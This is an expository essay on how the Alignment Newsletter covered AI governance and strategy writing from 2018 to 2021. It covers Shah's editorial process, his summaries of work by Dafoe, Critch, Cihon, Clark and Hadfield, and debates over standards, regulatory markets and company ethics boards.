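# How the Alignment Newsletter covered AI governance and strategy writing, 2018 to 2021

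## What the newsletter was and how an item got into it

The Alignment Newsletter was a mostly weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out the first public issue on 9 April 2018. Issues mostly covered technical alignment, meaning research on the systems themselves, such as how to learn what a person wants from feedback or how to find inputs on which a neural network fails. Writing on AI governance, the study and design of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, usually appeared in a standing section headed "AI strategy and policy". Shah's index of the issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), ends at #173. Robert Miles, who recorded the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, released the audio version of that issue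 in July 2022.

The digest started as a favor to Shah's colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He had moved there at the start of the fourth year of his doctorate, which he began in program synthesis, according to the biography printed with his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* At a CHAI seminar, someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for this and offered to do the whole job, he recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). To save people more time, he added a short summary of each paper and a note on who should read it. The emails stayed inside CHAI for just under two months. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the public launch alongside that of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that opened the same year and soon gave Shah much more to cover.

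Shah wrote for technical safety researchers and assumed that they knew his jargon. He most wanted them to learn about parts of the field other than their own, which is probably why a technical digest had a policy section at all. It is less clear who read it. By April 2019 it had 889 subscribers, and Shah estimated that all the technical safety, strategy and policy researchers in the field would account for only 100 to 200 of them. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Six were researchers who had shown no public interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster), four belonged to the community concerned with that risk, and he could not trace five. The rest were students, people at AI startups, sympathetic AI researchers and interested onlookers. He had no category for people who worked on policy. A CHAI colleague who recommended the newsletter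 in Rosie Campbell's *Ai Newsletters* (2018) described it as a newsletter on technical AI safety.

The policy section drew on a handful of research groups, three of which appeared repeatedly. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, studied large-scale questions about humanity's future until it closed in April 2024. Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which developed within FHI and studies how institutions should handle advanced AI. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became a separate non-profit, so for most of the newsletter's run a GovAI paper was also an Oxford paper. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, works on AI as a matter of national security. CSET had its own monthly digest, *policy.ai*, which was a better source of policy news than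 Shah's email. In it, Friedland covered topics such as the US Army's plans for AI, Russia's AI strategy and visa denials for researchers.

### From a paper to the email

Shah told readers to think of him as someone who kept a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and "incidentally" mailed out a list of the changes each week. He found material in other newsletters, on blogs, on Twitter and through a site that recommended new preprints, though by spring 2019 the site had mostly stopped being useful to him. Deciding whether to include an item took about five minutes, while reading it properly and writing it up took longer.

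A paper or post that passed became a row in the spreadsheet, filed under a category such as reward learning, interpretability, or AI strategy and policy. Shah then wrote a summary if he had time, and an opinion if he had one. A script he had written turned the new rows into an email. It raised an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if the "Summarizer" column contained an unknown name (a blank meant Shah). A special tag let a writer refer back to an older entry, and the script filled in the link. In the first year, each issue took Shah about 15 hours. By the end of that year, 8 to 10 of those were hours he would not otherwise have spent reading and summarizing.

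Other people later took over some of this. Shah (2019), in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, advertised for guest summarizers and for a publisher to assemble the finished entries, have them proofread, fix typos and update the database. Within weeks Georg Arndt had the publishing job, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The job, as Shah advertised it, began once the summaries and opinions were written and did not include choosing items. This limits any conflict of interest from Arndt's affiliation with FHI in 2021, given how much FHI and GovAI work the newsletter covered.

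Entries took several forms, all of which appeared in the policy section at some point. The simplest was a title with a link. In *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, Shah (2018) included only one such link in the policy section, to a US congressional hearing on AI and public policy. He had started using bare links in the fourth internal issue at CHAI, when he found that he could not summarize everything he had collected. He eventually dropped them from the email because hardly anyone seemed to click on them. Another early shortcut was to refer readers to *Import AI*, Jack Clark's weekly newsletter. In one issue from April 2018, three of the four policy entries were referrals of this kind, one with a comment from Shah.

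Next came the summary on its own, and then the summary with an opinion. The opinion had its own label, "My opinion" in 2018 and "Rohin's opinion" once other people were writing too. Shah thought opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that people who write papers believe in them, and that many papers are written to look impressive, so a reader from another subfield needs to hear from a researcher who did not do the work.

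A highlight was an entry that Shah moved to the top of the issue because he thought researchers should know about it. The entry's usual section then listed only its title and a note that the summary was above, so the policy section alone doesn't show all of the newsletter's governance coverage. In that same April 2018 issue, the fourth policy entry was the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of the principles behind its mission. It takes up a single line under the policy heading, while the summary and Shah's enthusiastic opinion are in the highlights. Policy work could also lead an issue, as when Shah titled #55 after a proposal for regulatory markets, in which licensed private regulators would compete to make companies meet goals set by government.

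### The editorial policy in issue #149

For three years readers had to infer how Shah chose items. In a spring 2021 survey, a couple of them asked him to state his rules, and he did so about a month later in issue #149. By then he worked at the AI company DeepMind, and the issue carries a note that the views in it are his own. He said the policy described what he did in practice, which might change, and he did not commit to following it.

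To be summarized, an article had to present something conceptually new that the newsletter had not already covered, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. Replications usually did not qualify unless Shah had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way the knowledge might help an alignment researcher. At first this meant a few subfields, which he could cover almost completely. As his interests widened, he stopped trying to be comprehensive and relied on quick judgments of how exciting a paper was likely to be, so the newsletter left out many good and relevant articles. He still tried to cover nearly every high-quality article directly about alignment.

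Highlights had to pass a separate test, which was whether most technical alignment researchers would find them useful to read. Shah distinguished this from quality. He gave the example of a paper full of practical tricks for making systems learn from human feedback, which could be excellent and very influential but still not be a highlight, because most alignment researchers do not build such systems.

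Shah wrote nothing specific about governance in the policy, and #149 itself has no policy section, but his general tests still affected governance writing. He promised near-complete coverage only of work directly about alignment, so a paper on export controls or standards bodies had to get in by being useful to somebody doing technical work. The novelty test would also have kept out much of what policy people read every week, such as news of a bill moving through committee or a regulator's updated guidance, which can matter a great deal without containing any new idea. A paper's absence from the policy section is therefore weak evidence of what Shah thought of it. A month earlier, in his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he had warned readers more generally not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He was by then choosing articles partly by how well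 they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and he expected other researchers to pick quite a different set.

Under the same policy, a summary contained claims that the original writers would agree with, and Shah often let them comment on a draft. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If a doubtful claim was central to the article, he kept it and typically put his disagreement in the opinion, unless he had already made the point in an earlier issue or explaining it would take too long. So a summary of a policy paper is accurate about what it includes, but it is a poor guide to everything the paper argues, since a side argument may be missing because it was minor or because Shah did not believe it.

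### The rule against strong criticism

Before the public launch, Shah decided that the newsletter would not carry strong critiques of particular research. He gave his reasons a year later in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. The main one was that his criticisms tended to be wrong, or at least too strong. When he had a negative impression of a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion of it, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they write down. He thought the same would be true of any summarizer. He also wanted to give space to views he disagreed with, since so many people in the field read the newsletter, and he did not want to alienate anyone, even with fair criticism.

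Shah acknowledged that a writer who holds back part of what he believes is more likely to say something false by accident or leave a wrong impression. The rule also limited disagreement, which is one of the main ways a field makes progress. This bothered him less, because he could still disagree on the Alignment Forum, by email, in person, and in a private edition of the newsletter that went only to CHAI. The script produced both editions from the same spreadsheet, but only the private one included the strong critiques. He also expected the rule to lose him some readers, since arguments are more fun to read than summaries.

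Milder disagreement was allowed. In an essay covered in #3, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan argued that the excitement about human-like AI distracts from more useful systems. Shah agreed that the media overhyped the subject, but objected to Jordan's claim that human-like AI would not be enough to build things like self-driving cars. He asked why such an AI could not do whatever human engineers do, and wished that Jordan had engaged more with that argument.

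A lukewarm opinion on a policy paper is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose Shah summarized a plan for a new regulator and added only that the idea was interesting and that he was unsure it would work. He may have meant exactly that, or he may have thought the plan hopeless and told CHAI so, and readers can't tell which from the public text. Praise is easier to interpret because the rule gave him no reason to tone it down. He said, for example, that he was very excited about the OpenAI Charter. His opinions on policy papers also call for extra caution because his training was technical. If he expected to misjudge alignment papers until he had talked to their authors, he presumably misjudged governance papers at least as often.

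### Could one newsletter make a field agree?

Part of this rule was meant to guard against what economists call an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, then mistake the resulting agreement for independent evidence. Shah thought nearly everyone in AI safety read the newsletter, and worried that they might all come to believe something because it had appeared there, then grow too confident because everyone else believed it too.

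He considered this the only potential harm worth serious attention, apart from the time the newsletter took, and he still thought the danger small. Each issue covered so much that only the big ideas he repeated often could plausibly stick with everybody. The clearest example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the threat is typically a superintelligent agent pursuing a badly chosen goal. That picture was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a whole paradigm merely because their colleagues had, though they might give it too much weight.

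This is decent evidence about alignment, where readers had their own views to compare with Shah's, but weaker evidence about governance. Shah told a reader who thought the risk very low that he worried mostly about researchers who agreed too readily about areas other than their own. A technical researcher reading the policy section was in that position. Shah added that keeping opinions visibly separate from summaries helped, but he was not confident that this was enough. His other safeguard was to present opposing views as well as he could, but in the August 2019 call for contributors he admitted that he had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He hoped that more writers would bring in more opinions.

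## How it presented the aims of governance research

In issue #22, Shah highlighted Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) but did not summarize it because it was too long and covered too much ground. He still "highly recommend[ed]" it, even to people who meant to work mainly on technical problems. The policy section listed it again, with the incorrect note "Summarized in the highlights!"

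Dafoe warned readers not to expect to digest the long document in one sitting, and thought that getting up to speed in the field could take several months.

He described the problem as how to devise global norms, policies and institutions that make the development and use of advanced AI go well. He gave the example of a leading lab that concludes, a year from now, that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. In this scenario, nobody knows which ability will come first, or how hard it will be to build the systems safely. Governance research is meant to give labs, governments and the public some idea of what to do when that situation comes.

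Dafoe listed four ways the transition could end in catastrophe. Lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make a totalitarian state very hard to remove. AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. Somebody could build superhuman systems whose values do not match human ones, the risk Shah's technical readers knew best. Even without these disasters, competition could gradually destroy what people care about, because anyone who refused to trade their values for power would fall behind.

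Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI will be able to do and when, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the conflicting interests of companies, governments and publics, like those of a city's developers, businesses and residents. "Ideal governance" corresponds to the master plan, and he admitted it was the least developed part of the agenda.

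Technical readers probably had most to gain from the chapter on AI safety, in which Dafoe asked how much safety would cost. On the most optimistic view he listed, preventing catastrophe would cost 1–10% as much as developing the system. The figure is 10–100% on a middle view and more than 100% on the most pessimistic. The world can probably manage without radical new institutions if safety is cheap and a small lead over rivals is worth little. If safety is expensive and a small lead is worth a great deal, rivals will be tempted to skimp on safety, and the governance problem becomes much harder. For that case, Dafoe sketched international bodies ranging from an agency that only sets safety standards to one with a monopoly on the dangerous technology.

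Much of the agenda consists of open questions, so a short summary might have done little more than list its topics. But subscribers who read only the email learned that governance research was worth knowing about and almost nothing about its aims.

### CSET and the Toner interview

In spring 2019 Shah introduced readers to more immediate governance work. *Alignment Newsletter* #55 includes an entry on a *Rationally Speaking* podcast episode in which Julia Galef interviewed Helen Toner on misconceptions about China and AI. Toner was director of strategy at CSET, a center at Georgetown. Shah said in one sentence that the conversation covered AI policy, China and CSET, then listed some of Toner's opinions that had stood out to him.

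CSET was only a few months old, so an interview with one of its staff was a natural introduction. Shah put the interview in the policy section and two proposals for standards and regulation in the highlights of the same issue. He covered CSET and policy work again in #61.

### Dafoe's case for a broad field

In September 2020, Shah fully summarized Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) in *Alignment Newsletter* #118. The essay is about how governance research could help, which #22 had not explained.

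Many people concerned about the long-term future came to AI governance by imagining a single AI agent far more capable than any human, so they tend to worry about accidents, in which the agent itself does harm, and misuse, in which a bad actor uses it to do harm. Dafoe thought this picture was valuable but too narrow. The world might instead contain an ecology of AI systems, many of them closer to services or corporations than to agents. Or AI might be a general purpose technology like electricity, transforming economies and armies through individually mundane applications.

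On either of these views, some of the worst outcomes are structural risks, meaning harms that arise from how AI changes economies, politics or military balances rather than from a single accident or bad actor. Dafoe compared them to the effects of the combustion engine, an analogy Shah left out. The engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for them. Dafoe had already called such dangers "systemic risks" in the 2018 agenda and said that researchers relatively neglected them.

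Shah kept two examples of why this makes the field so broad. AI could make nuclear war more likely if better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors made it easier to find an enemy's weapons and destroy them first. Studying that requires understanding deterrence, cyberweapons and how vulnerable each side is to a first strike. AI could also strengthen authoritarian rule through surveillance, the displacement of workers and winner-take-all global markets. An expert on one of these subjects may know very little about the other. Dafoe therefore wanted the field to be a "metropolis", densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island.

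Dafoe also rejected what he called the product model, on which research is valuable because it answers specific questions. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research came from other things, such as training junior researchers, building networks, and giving authority to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. Those people can then advise whoever makes an important decision when it arises. Shah explained this but left out the 80% figure and a footnote that might have surprised his readers, in which Dafoe put the research product at less than half the value even in AI safety. Dafoe still thought most people should aim to produce good research, and that the other benefits would mostly follow from it.

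Dafoe's main evidence was historical. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But the attempt at international control in 1945–46 depended on things no one could have planned for decades earlier, including espionage, American public opinion and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that any detailed plan for controlling AI made many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that people who had tried to make one would be better prepared. This is a plausible reading of a single case, and the 80% figure is his own estimate rather than a measurement.

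One commenter on the essay objected to Dafoe's claim that intense competition makes people cut corners on safety. The commenter said that buyers of cars and baby products often pay more for safety, so the real problem is harm to third parties. Dafoe answered that he meant the part of safety that does not help a competitor win, and that a competitor may sacrifice it even when nobody else bears the risk. Another reader doubted that a Manhattan project for superintelligence and policies to protect equality belonged in the same field. The reply was that the expertise overlaps, and that researchers do not yet know which problems are most pressing.

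### Critch's case for many systems and many people

Shah paired the essay with *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast in which Lucas Perry interviewed Critch, a research scientist at CHAI. They discussed the report usually called ARCHES, which Critch had written with David Krueger. CHAI announced the report in May 2020 as an attempt to explain how 29 directions in AI research bear on existential risk.

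ARCHES centers on "prepotent" AI. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* defines a system as prepotent if its development would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. CHAI described this as a weaker property than superintelligence, likely to arrive sooner and still enough to pose a substantial existential threat. Shah had already highlighted the report in issue #103. According to a comment on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, the summary in that issue left out the report's 29 research directions because they would have made it too long.

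In #118, Shah focused on how Critch chose between problems. Critch aimed to prevent literal human extinction rather than pursue vaguer goals such as protecting humanity's potential. Most alignment research deals with one AI system and one person, which Critch called the "single-single" case. Intent alignment, or getting a system to try to do what its operator wants, is usually a problem of this kind. Survival depends on the "multi-multi" case, in which many systems act in a world of many people. It isn't clear that alignment has a meaning there, because humanity may not have a single set of wishes.

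Critch accepted that the single-single problem was an important part of the larger one, but he expected companies to work on it anyway because they want products that do what customers ask. Failures among many systems and many people are different, because often no one is clearly responsible. Shah gave the example of a patient who gets a huge medical bill because somebody failed to file an authorization form. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the right form or warned that it was missing. The process stays broken because fixing it is nobody's job. Critch thought extra research would do the most good on problems like that. He would steer someone with no preference first toward systems that serve several parties, then toward transparency, then toward robustness. He thought it mattered much more than this order that people find relevant work they enjoyed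 intellectually.

The argument for extinction was more speculative. Humans need the temperature and composition of the atmosphere to stay within narrow limits, and machines mostly do not. Critch argued that if powerful systems pushed the world in an arbitrary direction without good coordination, they would eventually push it outside those limits. He disliked the obvious solution of having one group build a powerful system and take over, since many people would resist it and the result would have a single point of failure.

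### Governance or intent alignment?

Shah thought Dafoe and Critch shared an increasingly common view that there will be many different AI systems, that they will create problems beyond intent alignment, and that people should work on those problems. He then asked what this meant for a reader with technical computer science skills. He judged the options by importance, neglectedness, tractability and personal fit, much the same criteria that Dafoe had recommended in 2018 for choosing research questions.

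On importance, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment at 10%, assuming that longtermists (people who give priority to effects on the far future) did nothing to prevent it. He had heard estimates from below 1% to 80%, but those usually did not make the same assumption, so they are not strictly comparable. He was inclined to give structural and multi-multi risks a similar weight, though he found them harder to estimate.

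Shah's main disagreement with Critch was about the likely source of extinction. Critch thought it was far more likely to come from interactions among many systems and people. Shah was less convinced because governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent that sort of harm, especially harm that could cause extinction.

Shah considered governance more neglected than intent alignment, which counted in its favor. He had already allowed for work outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He guessed that, within the movement, intent alignment received 10 to 100 times as much effort as governance and multi-multi problems, with an even wider gap among people with technical skills.

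Shah thought intent alignment was more tractable because it was a single technical problem with comparatively little uncertainty about what needed solving, whereas building Dafoe's metropolis would take a great deal of expertise. He therefore expected the same amount of work to achieve more on intent alignment. But he also suspected that creating prestigious experts in a policy area was easier than solving a hard technical problem that lies mostly in the future, which would favor governance work. He thought Critch was more hopeful than he was that technical research could help with multi-multi problems, which in Shah's view humanity had mostly handled through governance and regulation.

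Shah ended up "pretty uncertain" about which area to recommend to someone with technical skills, assuming equal personal fit. He was much more inclined to recommend some part of AI governance to generalists, again depending on fit, and Critch agreed.

Shah did not combine his numbers, but the result would depend heavily on tractability. In a rough model, the value of one more researcher is proportional to the size of the risk and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. If the two risks were equal in size and equally tractable, and governance had 10 to 100 times fewer people, an extra person would do 10 to 100 times more good there. Since Shah was undecided, he must have believed either that intent alignment was more tractable by roughly the same factor, or that the value of extra researchers falls much more slowly than the model assumes. He gave no figure for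 either, so his verdict is hard to check.

A commenter under #118 who wrote as an author of ARCHES disagreed with Critch, so this was presumably Krueger. He did not expect economic incentives to solve even the single-single problem well enough or soon enough. Shah agreed that his 10% came from this, and said it might be a large part of why he worked on intent alignment and Critch did not.

Shah and the commenter differed more over whether institutions could cope. The commenter asked Shah to imagine that everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly accepted the commenter's prediction about that case but was not persuaded, because his optimism assumed there would be no jump of that size. When the commenter said that institutions were already failing to keep up with technology, Shah answered that American institutions provided water and electricity, taught children to read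 and had avoided nuclear war. He thought deepfakes and facial recognition were "small potatoes" by comparison. The commenter brought up climate change, and Shah conceded that it counted against his view, though probably less than the commenter believed. It is a serious counterexample because the harm builds up through many people's actions and no single actor is to blame, which is the pattern Critch was worried about.

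### Research that governance will need

Two months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) turned his argument into a ranking of technical fields. Shah summarized it in #128, which he titled *Prioritizing research on AI existential safety based on its application to governance demands*. A governance demand is a property that society pressures AI developers to provide, such as fairness or not causing extinction. Critch wanted researchers to anticipate these demands and work out how to meet them. A demand is easier to turn into a legal or professional standard once somebody has shown that it can be met.

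Critch scored each field on its helpfulness to existential safety, its educational value for the researcher and its neglectedness. Shah reported only the helpfulness scores, because people disagreed about those most.

| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences; robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1 | Companies already have strong incentives to do it |
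| Training several AI agents together | 2 | It mostly helps people deploy fleets of agents, which may be dangerous |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are) | 3 | People could use the same understanding for harm |
| Minimizing side effects | 4 | It could prevent accidents and harm to outsiders |
| Fairness | 6 | It meets an existing demand and gets researchers thinking about society |
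| Human-robot interaction | 6 | It gets researchers thinking about real people |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | Parts of governance will need automating once events move too fast for humans |
| Accountability | 8 | Accountable systems may lead to accountable companies |
| Interpretability | 8 | It makes cooperation easier between rival institutions and countries |

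Critch's essay ranked much of mainstream alignment work near the bottom. Shah agreed with some of the commenters' objections to the essay and disagreed with Critch's relative ranking of the risks. But he suspected that he and Critch might agree about incentives, since his own estimate was as low as 10% mainly because companies already had strong incentives. If so, their dispute was about whether governance would be good enough by default, and Shah was much more optimistic about that than Critch.

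### Finding problems before solving them

In 2021 Shah highlighted *Solving for X?* (2021), a paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues on how governance researchers choose their problems. It criticizes the habit of picking a known problem, listing possible remedies and choosing the best one. Shah explained in *Alignment Newsletter* #138 that people who work this way reuse old analogies and solutions even where they no longer fit. They can mistake symptoms for causes, and they miss problems that current frameworks do not make obvious. They may also believe that nothing else will go wrong once they have finished the list.

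Liu and colleagues sorted governance work into levels. At level 0, existing institutions handle whatever comes up. At level 1, researchers work on a recognized problem such as deepfakes, perhaps by changing the rules. At level 2, they look for properties of AI that would be hard to accommodate with existing tools. At level 3, they look for considerations that could change the course of the whole world. Liu and colleagues argued for putting more effort into levels 2 and 3, alongside ordinary problem-solving.

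Autonomous weapons show the difference. A level 1 researcher might ask how to regulate visible strikes. But if AI also makes conflicts easier to predict and preempt, a country might replace drone strikes with high-tech operations that hardly anyone sees. War would then damage its reputation less, and the public would need new ways to scrutinize hidden violence. Finding this out early matters because a technology is easier to control before society depends on it.

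Shah hoped the paper would inspire much more work of this type, which he thought was quite neglected. He likened it to backchaining, a technique he often used in alignment, which means working back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. The comparison is loose, because backchaining needs a goal at the outset and Liu and colleagues were looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Shah cautioned that he was not a governance researcher and had no experience doing such work, so advice that sounded good to him might be wrong in a way he hadn't noticed.

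## How it judged proposals for standards, regulators and audits

In spring 2019 Shah opened issue #55 with two concrete governance proposals. Peter Cihon wanted people who cared about safety to influence international standards for AI. Jack Clark, the writer of *Import AI*, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wanted governments to create a market of private regulators. Shah could see how both ideas would work for self-driving cars. He was less sure they would work for alignment, for reasons that apply to most proposals for regulating AI.

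### International standards

In his GovAI report, Cihon used "standard" broadly. Shah explained that it could mean a product that many people build on, such as TensorFlow, Google's software library for making neural networks. It could also mean a process, such as a list of steps that developers follow.

Cihon thought that international standards could have more effect than national ones, because a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Governments that want to keep their companies therefore have a reason to relax their rules, and each relaxation puts pressure on other governments to do the same. A company gains much less by moving if the same standard applies abroad.

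He also thought that safety researchers could realistically shape them, because existing standards bodies are very responsive to expert opinion. Researchers could even write a standard privately and have an official body adopt it later, which is how the C programming language and PDF became international standards. Cihon hoped that people with this influence could make safety more prominent in the culture of AI development.

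Shah doubted the last step because he guessed that the most influential standards were "network standards" like TensorFlow, which spread because work is easier when everyone uses the same tool. Almost any common tool would bring that benefit, so he didn't see how such a standard could cause a cultural change unrelated to efficiency. But the report did persuade him that "enforced standards" matter, meaning those that organizations would ignore if nobody checked. Companies often comply with them to get a certificate that makes customers trust them.

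Certificates do much less to protect third parties, the problem that a commenter raised under Dafoe's essay. Third parties would suffer most of the worst harm from a misaligned AI system.

A few years later, a commenter raised a different doubt under *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a post about transformative AI. The commenter was presumably Cihon, since the comment mentioned "my initial report". It still valued standards as a way to spread good practices and as a precursor to regulation, but warned that they have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". Leading developers work out the best practices, and standards then spread them to everyone else. This raises the minimum level of safety across an industry, but does much less about the leading companies, which are the most likely to build the systems that alignment researchers worry about.

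Another commenter there, who was working with the US standards agency NIST for a master's dissertation, thought such agencies had so few resources that they would give outside research a lot of weight. That agrees with Cihon's point about access, though it is only one student's impression.

### A market for regulators

Clark (then at OpenAI, later a co-founder of Anthropic) and Hadfield proposed splitting the regulator's job in two. The government would decide what companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would also license private regulators and hold all of them to that goal. Every company would be legally required to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which.

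Each regulator would then decide how its clients should reach the goal. One might require adversarial training, in which engineers train a car's vision system on images designed to fool it. Another might win clients by finding a cheaper method that prevents just as many accidents.

Clark and Hadfield thought governments were too slow to write such detailed rules. Researchers know more about good practice, and under this scheme they could found regulatory startups. Competition would also give regulators a reason to invest in better tools. A bank regulator, for instance, could build machine-learning software that automatically samples transactions and checks how well the banks' own AI systems perform. Clark and Hadfield wanted these markets to operate internationally as well as nationally, which would help with Cihon's problem of companies moving abroad.

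Companies pay the regulators and can leave them, so a lenient regulator might attract the most clients. Shah noted in his summary that the plan only works if private regulators avoid capture, meaning that they don't end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, and if the market stays competitive and independent. The plan also depends heavily on whether the government can tell when a regulator's clients miss the goal, as it can with cars by counting accidents.

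Shah thought the proposal resembled an enforced standard, except that the government would enforce only the goal, not the process. He especially liked the idea that regulators could emerge "bottom-up" from researchers who had been thinking about what could go wrong, though he was unsure how likely that was.

The idea is still a proposal. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argued for it again in *Regulatory Markets*, citing two deficits. The "technical deficit" is that legislatures and regulators have trouble turning ordinary legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. The "democratic deficit" arises when governments leave technical standards to industry, because the people who write those standards also make choices about values, and the public cannot hold them to account. A market of regulators with publicly chosen goals might reduce both deficits. The difficulty that Shah raised in 2019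 is separate from both.

### Would rules help with alignment?

Shah judged both proposals by how much people could learn about alignment before a failure became catastrophic.

In one scenario, alignment is very hard and humanity gets a single attempt at it. Regulators would have to write rules that guarantee, without any testing, that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligent system, which Shah thought would be especially difficult. In the other, developers get plenty of experience with systems that fail in survivable ways and improve their methods as they go. Regulators could then learn which practices work and turn them into clear rules.

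Shah thought the second possibility more likely, partly because of Comprehensive AI Services, a view of the future similar to Dafoe's ecology of service-like systems. He did not yet know what rules he would choose, but he expected that people could develop useful ones with more experience.

The test explains why the car example suits Clark and Hadfield's scheme so well. The scheme needs a goal that the government can measure, and accident rates are measurable because there are many accidents and the world survives each one. A government can't measure the rate of a catastrophe that happens once and that no regulator survives. It could choose a substitute, such as a model's score on a safety test, but it would first have to know that the score predicts what a much more capable system will do, and finding that out is a large part of the alignment problem.

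Some months later, a reader objected in the comments, asking whether Shah thought ordinary government regulation would do any better in the case with only one attempt, or that no regulation could help. The reader thought rules could still be useful there by reducing races to the bottom on safety, and preferred to have well-informed people in charge of them, such as policy and technical safety staff from a top lab, rather than a less informed government agency.

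Shah agreed about races, but explained that he had been thinking of rules that address the technical problem directly. He again used cars to show the difference. A government can require crash tests, which give direct evidence that a car is safe. It can also require at least five person-years of safety analysis by people with a degree in automotive safety, which is evidence only that somebody thought about safety. As Shah remembered the paper, most of Clark and Hadfield's optimism concerned rules like the crash test, which are particularly hard to write if there is only one attempt. Rules requiring a certain amount of safety work seemed feasible to him in any scenario, and he put rules against races in the same group.

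This narrows the original test considerably, so that it counts against regulation that certifies an AI system as aligned but still allows for regulation that makes companies slow down, hire safety staff or give them enough time. But under those rules, a company can pay for five years of analysis and ignore the results. The rules also make less use of the distinctive feature of a regulatory market, because a government that prescribes the amount of work is regulating the process again. Shah did not answer the reader's question about whether private regulators would do better than public ones.

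### What companies did without being told

In #55, Shah also covered companies' attempts to govern themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper had written about an ethics council that Google announced and soon cancelled after a controversy. Piper objected that the council would have met four times a year and could only make recommendations. Piper thought that it, like similar committees at Facebook and Microsoft, was more about public relations than ethics. In Piper's view, a better council would include insiders and outsiders and make formal, detailed recommendations, and the public would learn whether the company had followed them.

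Shah broadly agreed, and could not imagine how a council could give proper advice on Google's AI projects in four meetings a year. He was less convinced by the remedy, because a council of Piper's kind would get most of its power from publicity. He thought that good decisions about AI ethics require either a technical background or a long conversation with someone who has one, and that the public can have neither. A council might therefore fail to get attention for a real problem, or cause outrage over something that closer examination would show was not a problem. He would have felt better about a board that could start investigations leading to fines, sue Google or offer specific channels for whistleblowers, though he had no idea how feasible any of this was.

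Piper had also praised OpenAI on Twitter as a large organization that was at least trying to engage with AI ethics, and that made public statements even when they were strange and bad for its image. Shah commented that, partly for this reason, he generally trusted OpenAI to try to do the right thing, and he disclosed that he knew and trusted many people there. So he wanted legal powers over Google but was fairly content to rely on good intentions at OpenAI. That may have fairly reflected what he knew, but most subscribers didn't know people at OpenAI and had no way to check.

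Shah returned to company ethics committees in 2020, when he summarized *Decision Points in AI Governance* by Jessica Cussins Newman in issue #115. She defined decision points as concrete actions to shape how people develop or use AI, where existing law and practice had not settled what to do. One of her three case studies was Microsoft's AETHER committee. Shah wrote that, unlike Google's board, it had influenced the company's decisions. The committee attributed this partly to support from executives, regular opportunities for employees and experts to participate, and close links with the legal team.

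AETHER is a counterexample to Piper's remark about Microsoft. It also suggests that an internal committee can matter without the power to sue or fine anyone, which Shah had wanted for Google. The evidence is thin because the committee itself supplied the explanation for its success. Shah gave no opinion on the paper, so it is unclear whether the case changed his mind.

Cussins Newman's next case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Because OpenAI feared misuse, it at first released only a smaller version, then larger ones in stages. AI researchers normally published everything, so the decision started an argument about when they should withhold their work.

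Issue #55 covered an early result of that argument. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, had held a dinner with OpenAI and other members of the AI community. In a post about it, Claire Leibowicz and colleagues reported that participants disagreed about how research should be reviewed before publication but agreed that everyone should follow the same rules. Shah thought this was right, because withholding a dangerous result achieves little if another group publishes all the details a few weeks later. He also thought getting everyone to accept a change would be "incredibly hard", but perhaps feasible among only the largest developers.

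Cussins Newman's account is more encouraging about acting alone. OpenAI broke with the norm before anyone else agreed to, and according to Shah's summary, this led to a large discussion and then to large changes in the field. Cussins Newman also drew practical lessons from the case about how a company can document a system's possible risks and stay in touch with its users. Still, a norm can change without binding anyone, and Shah's objection about the group that publishes a few weeks later applies to any developer that ignores the new norm.

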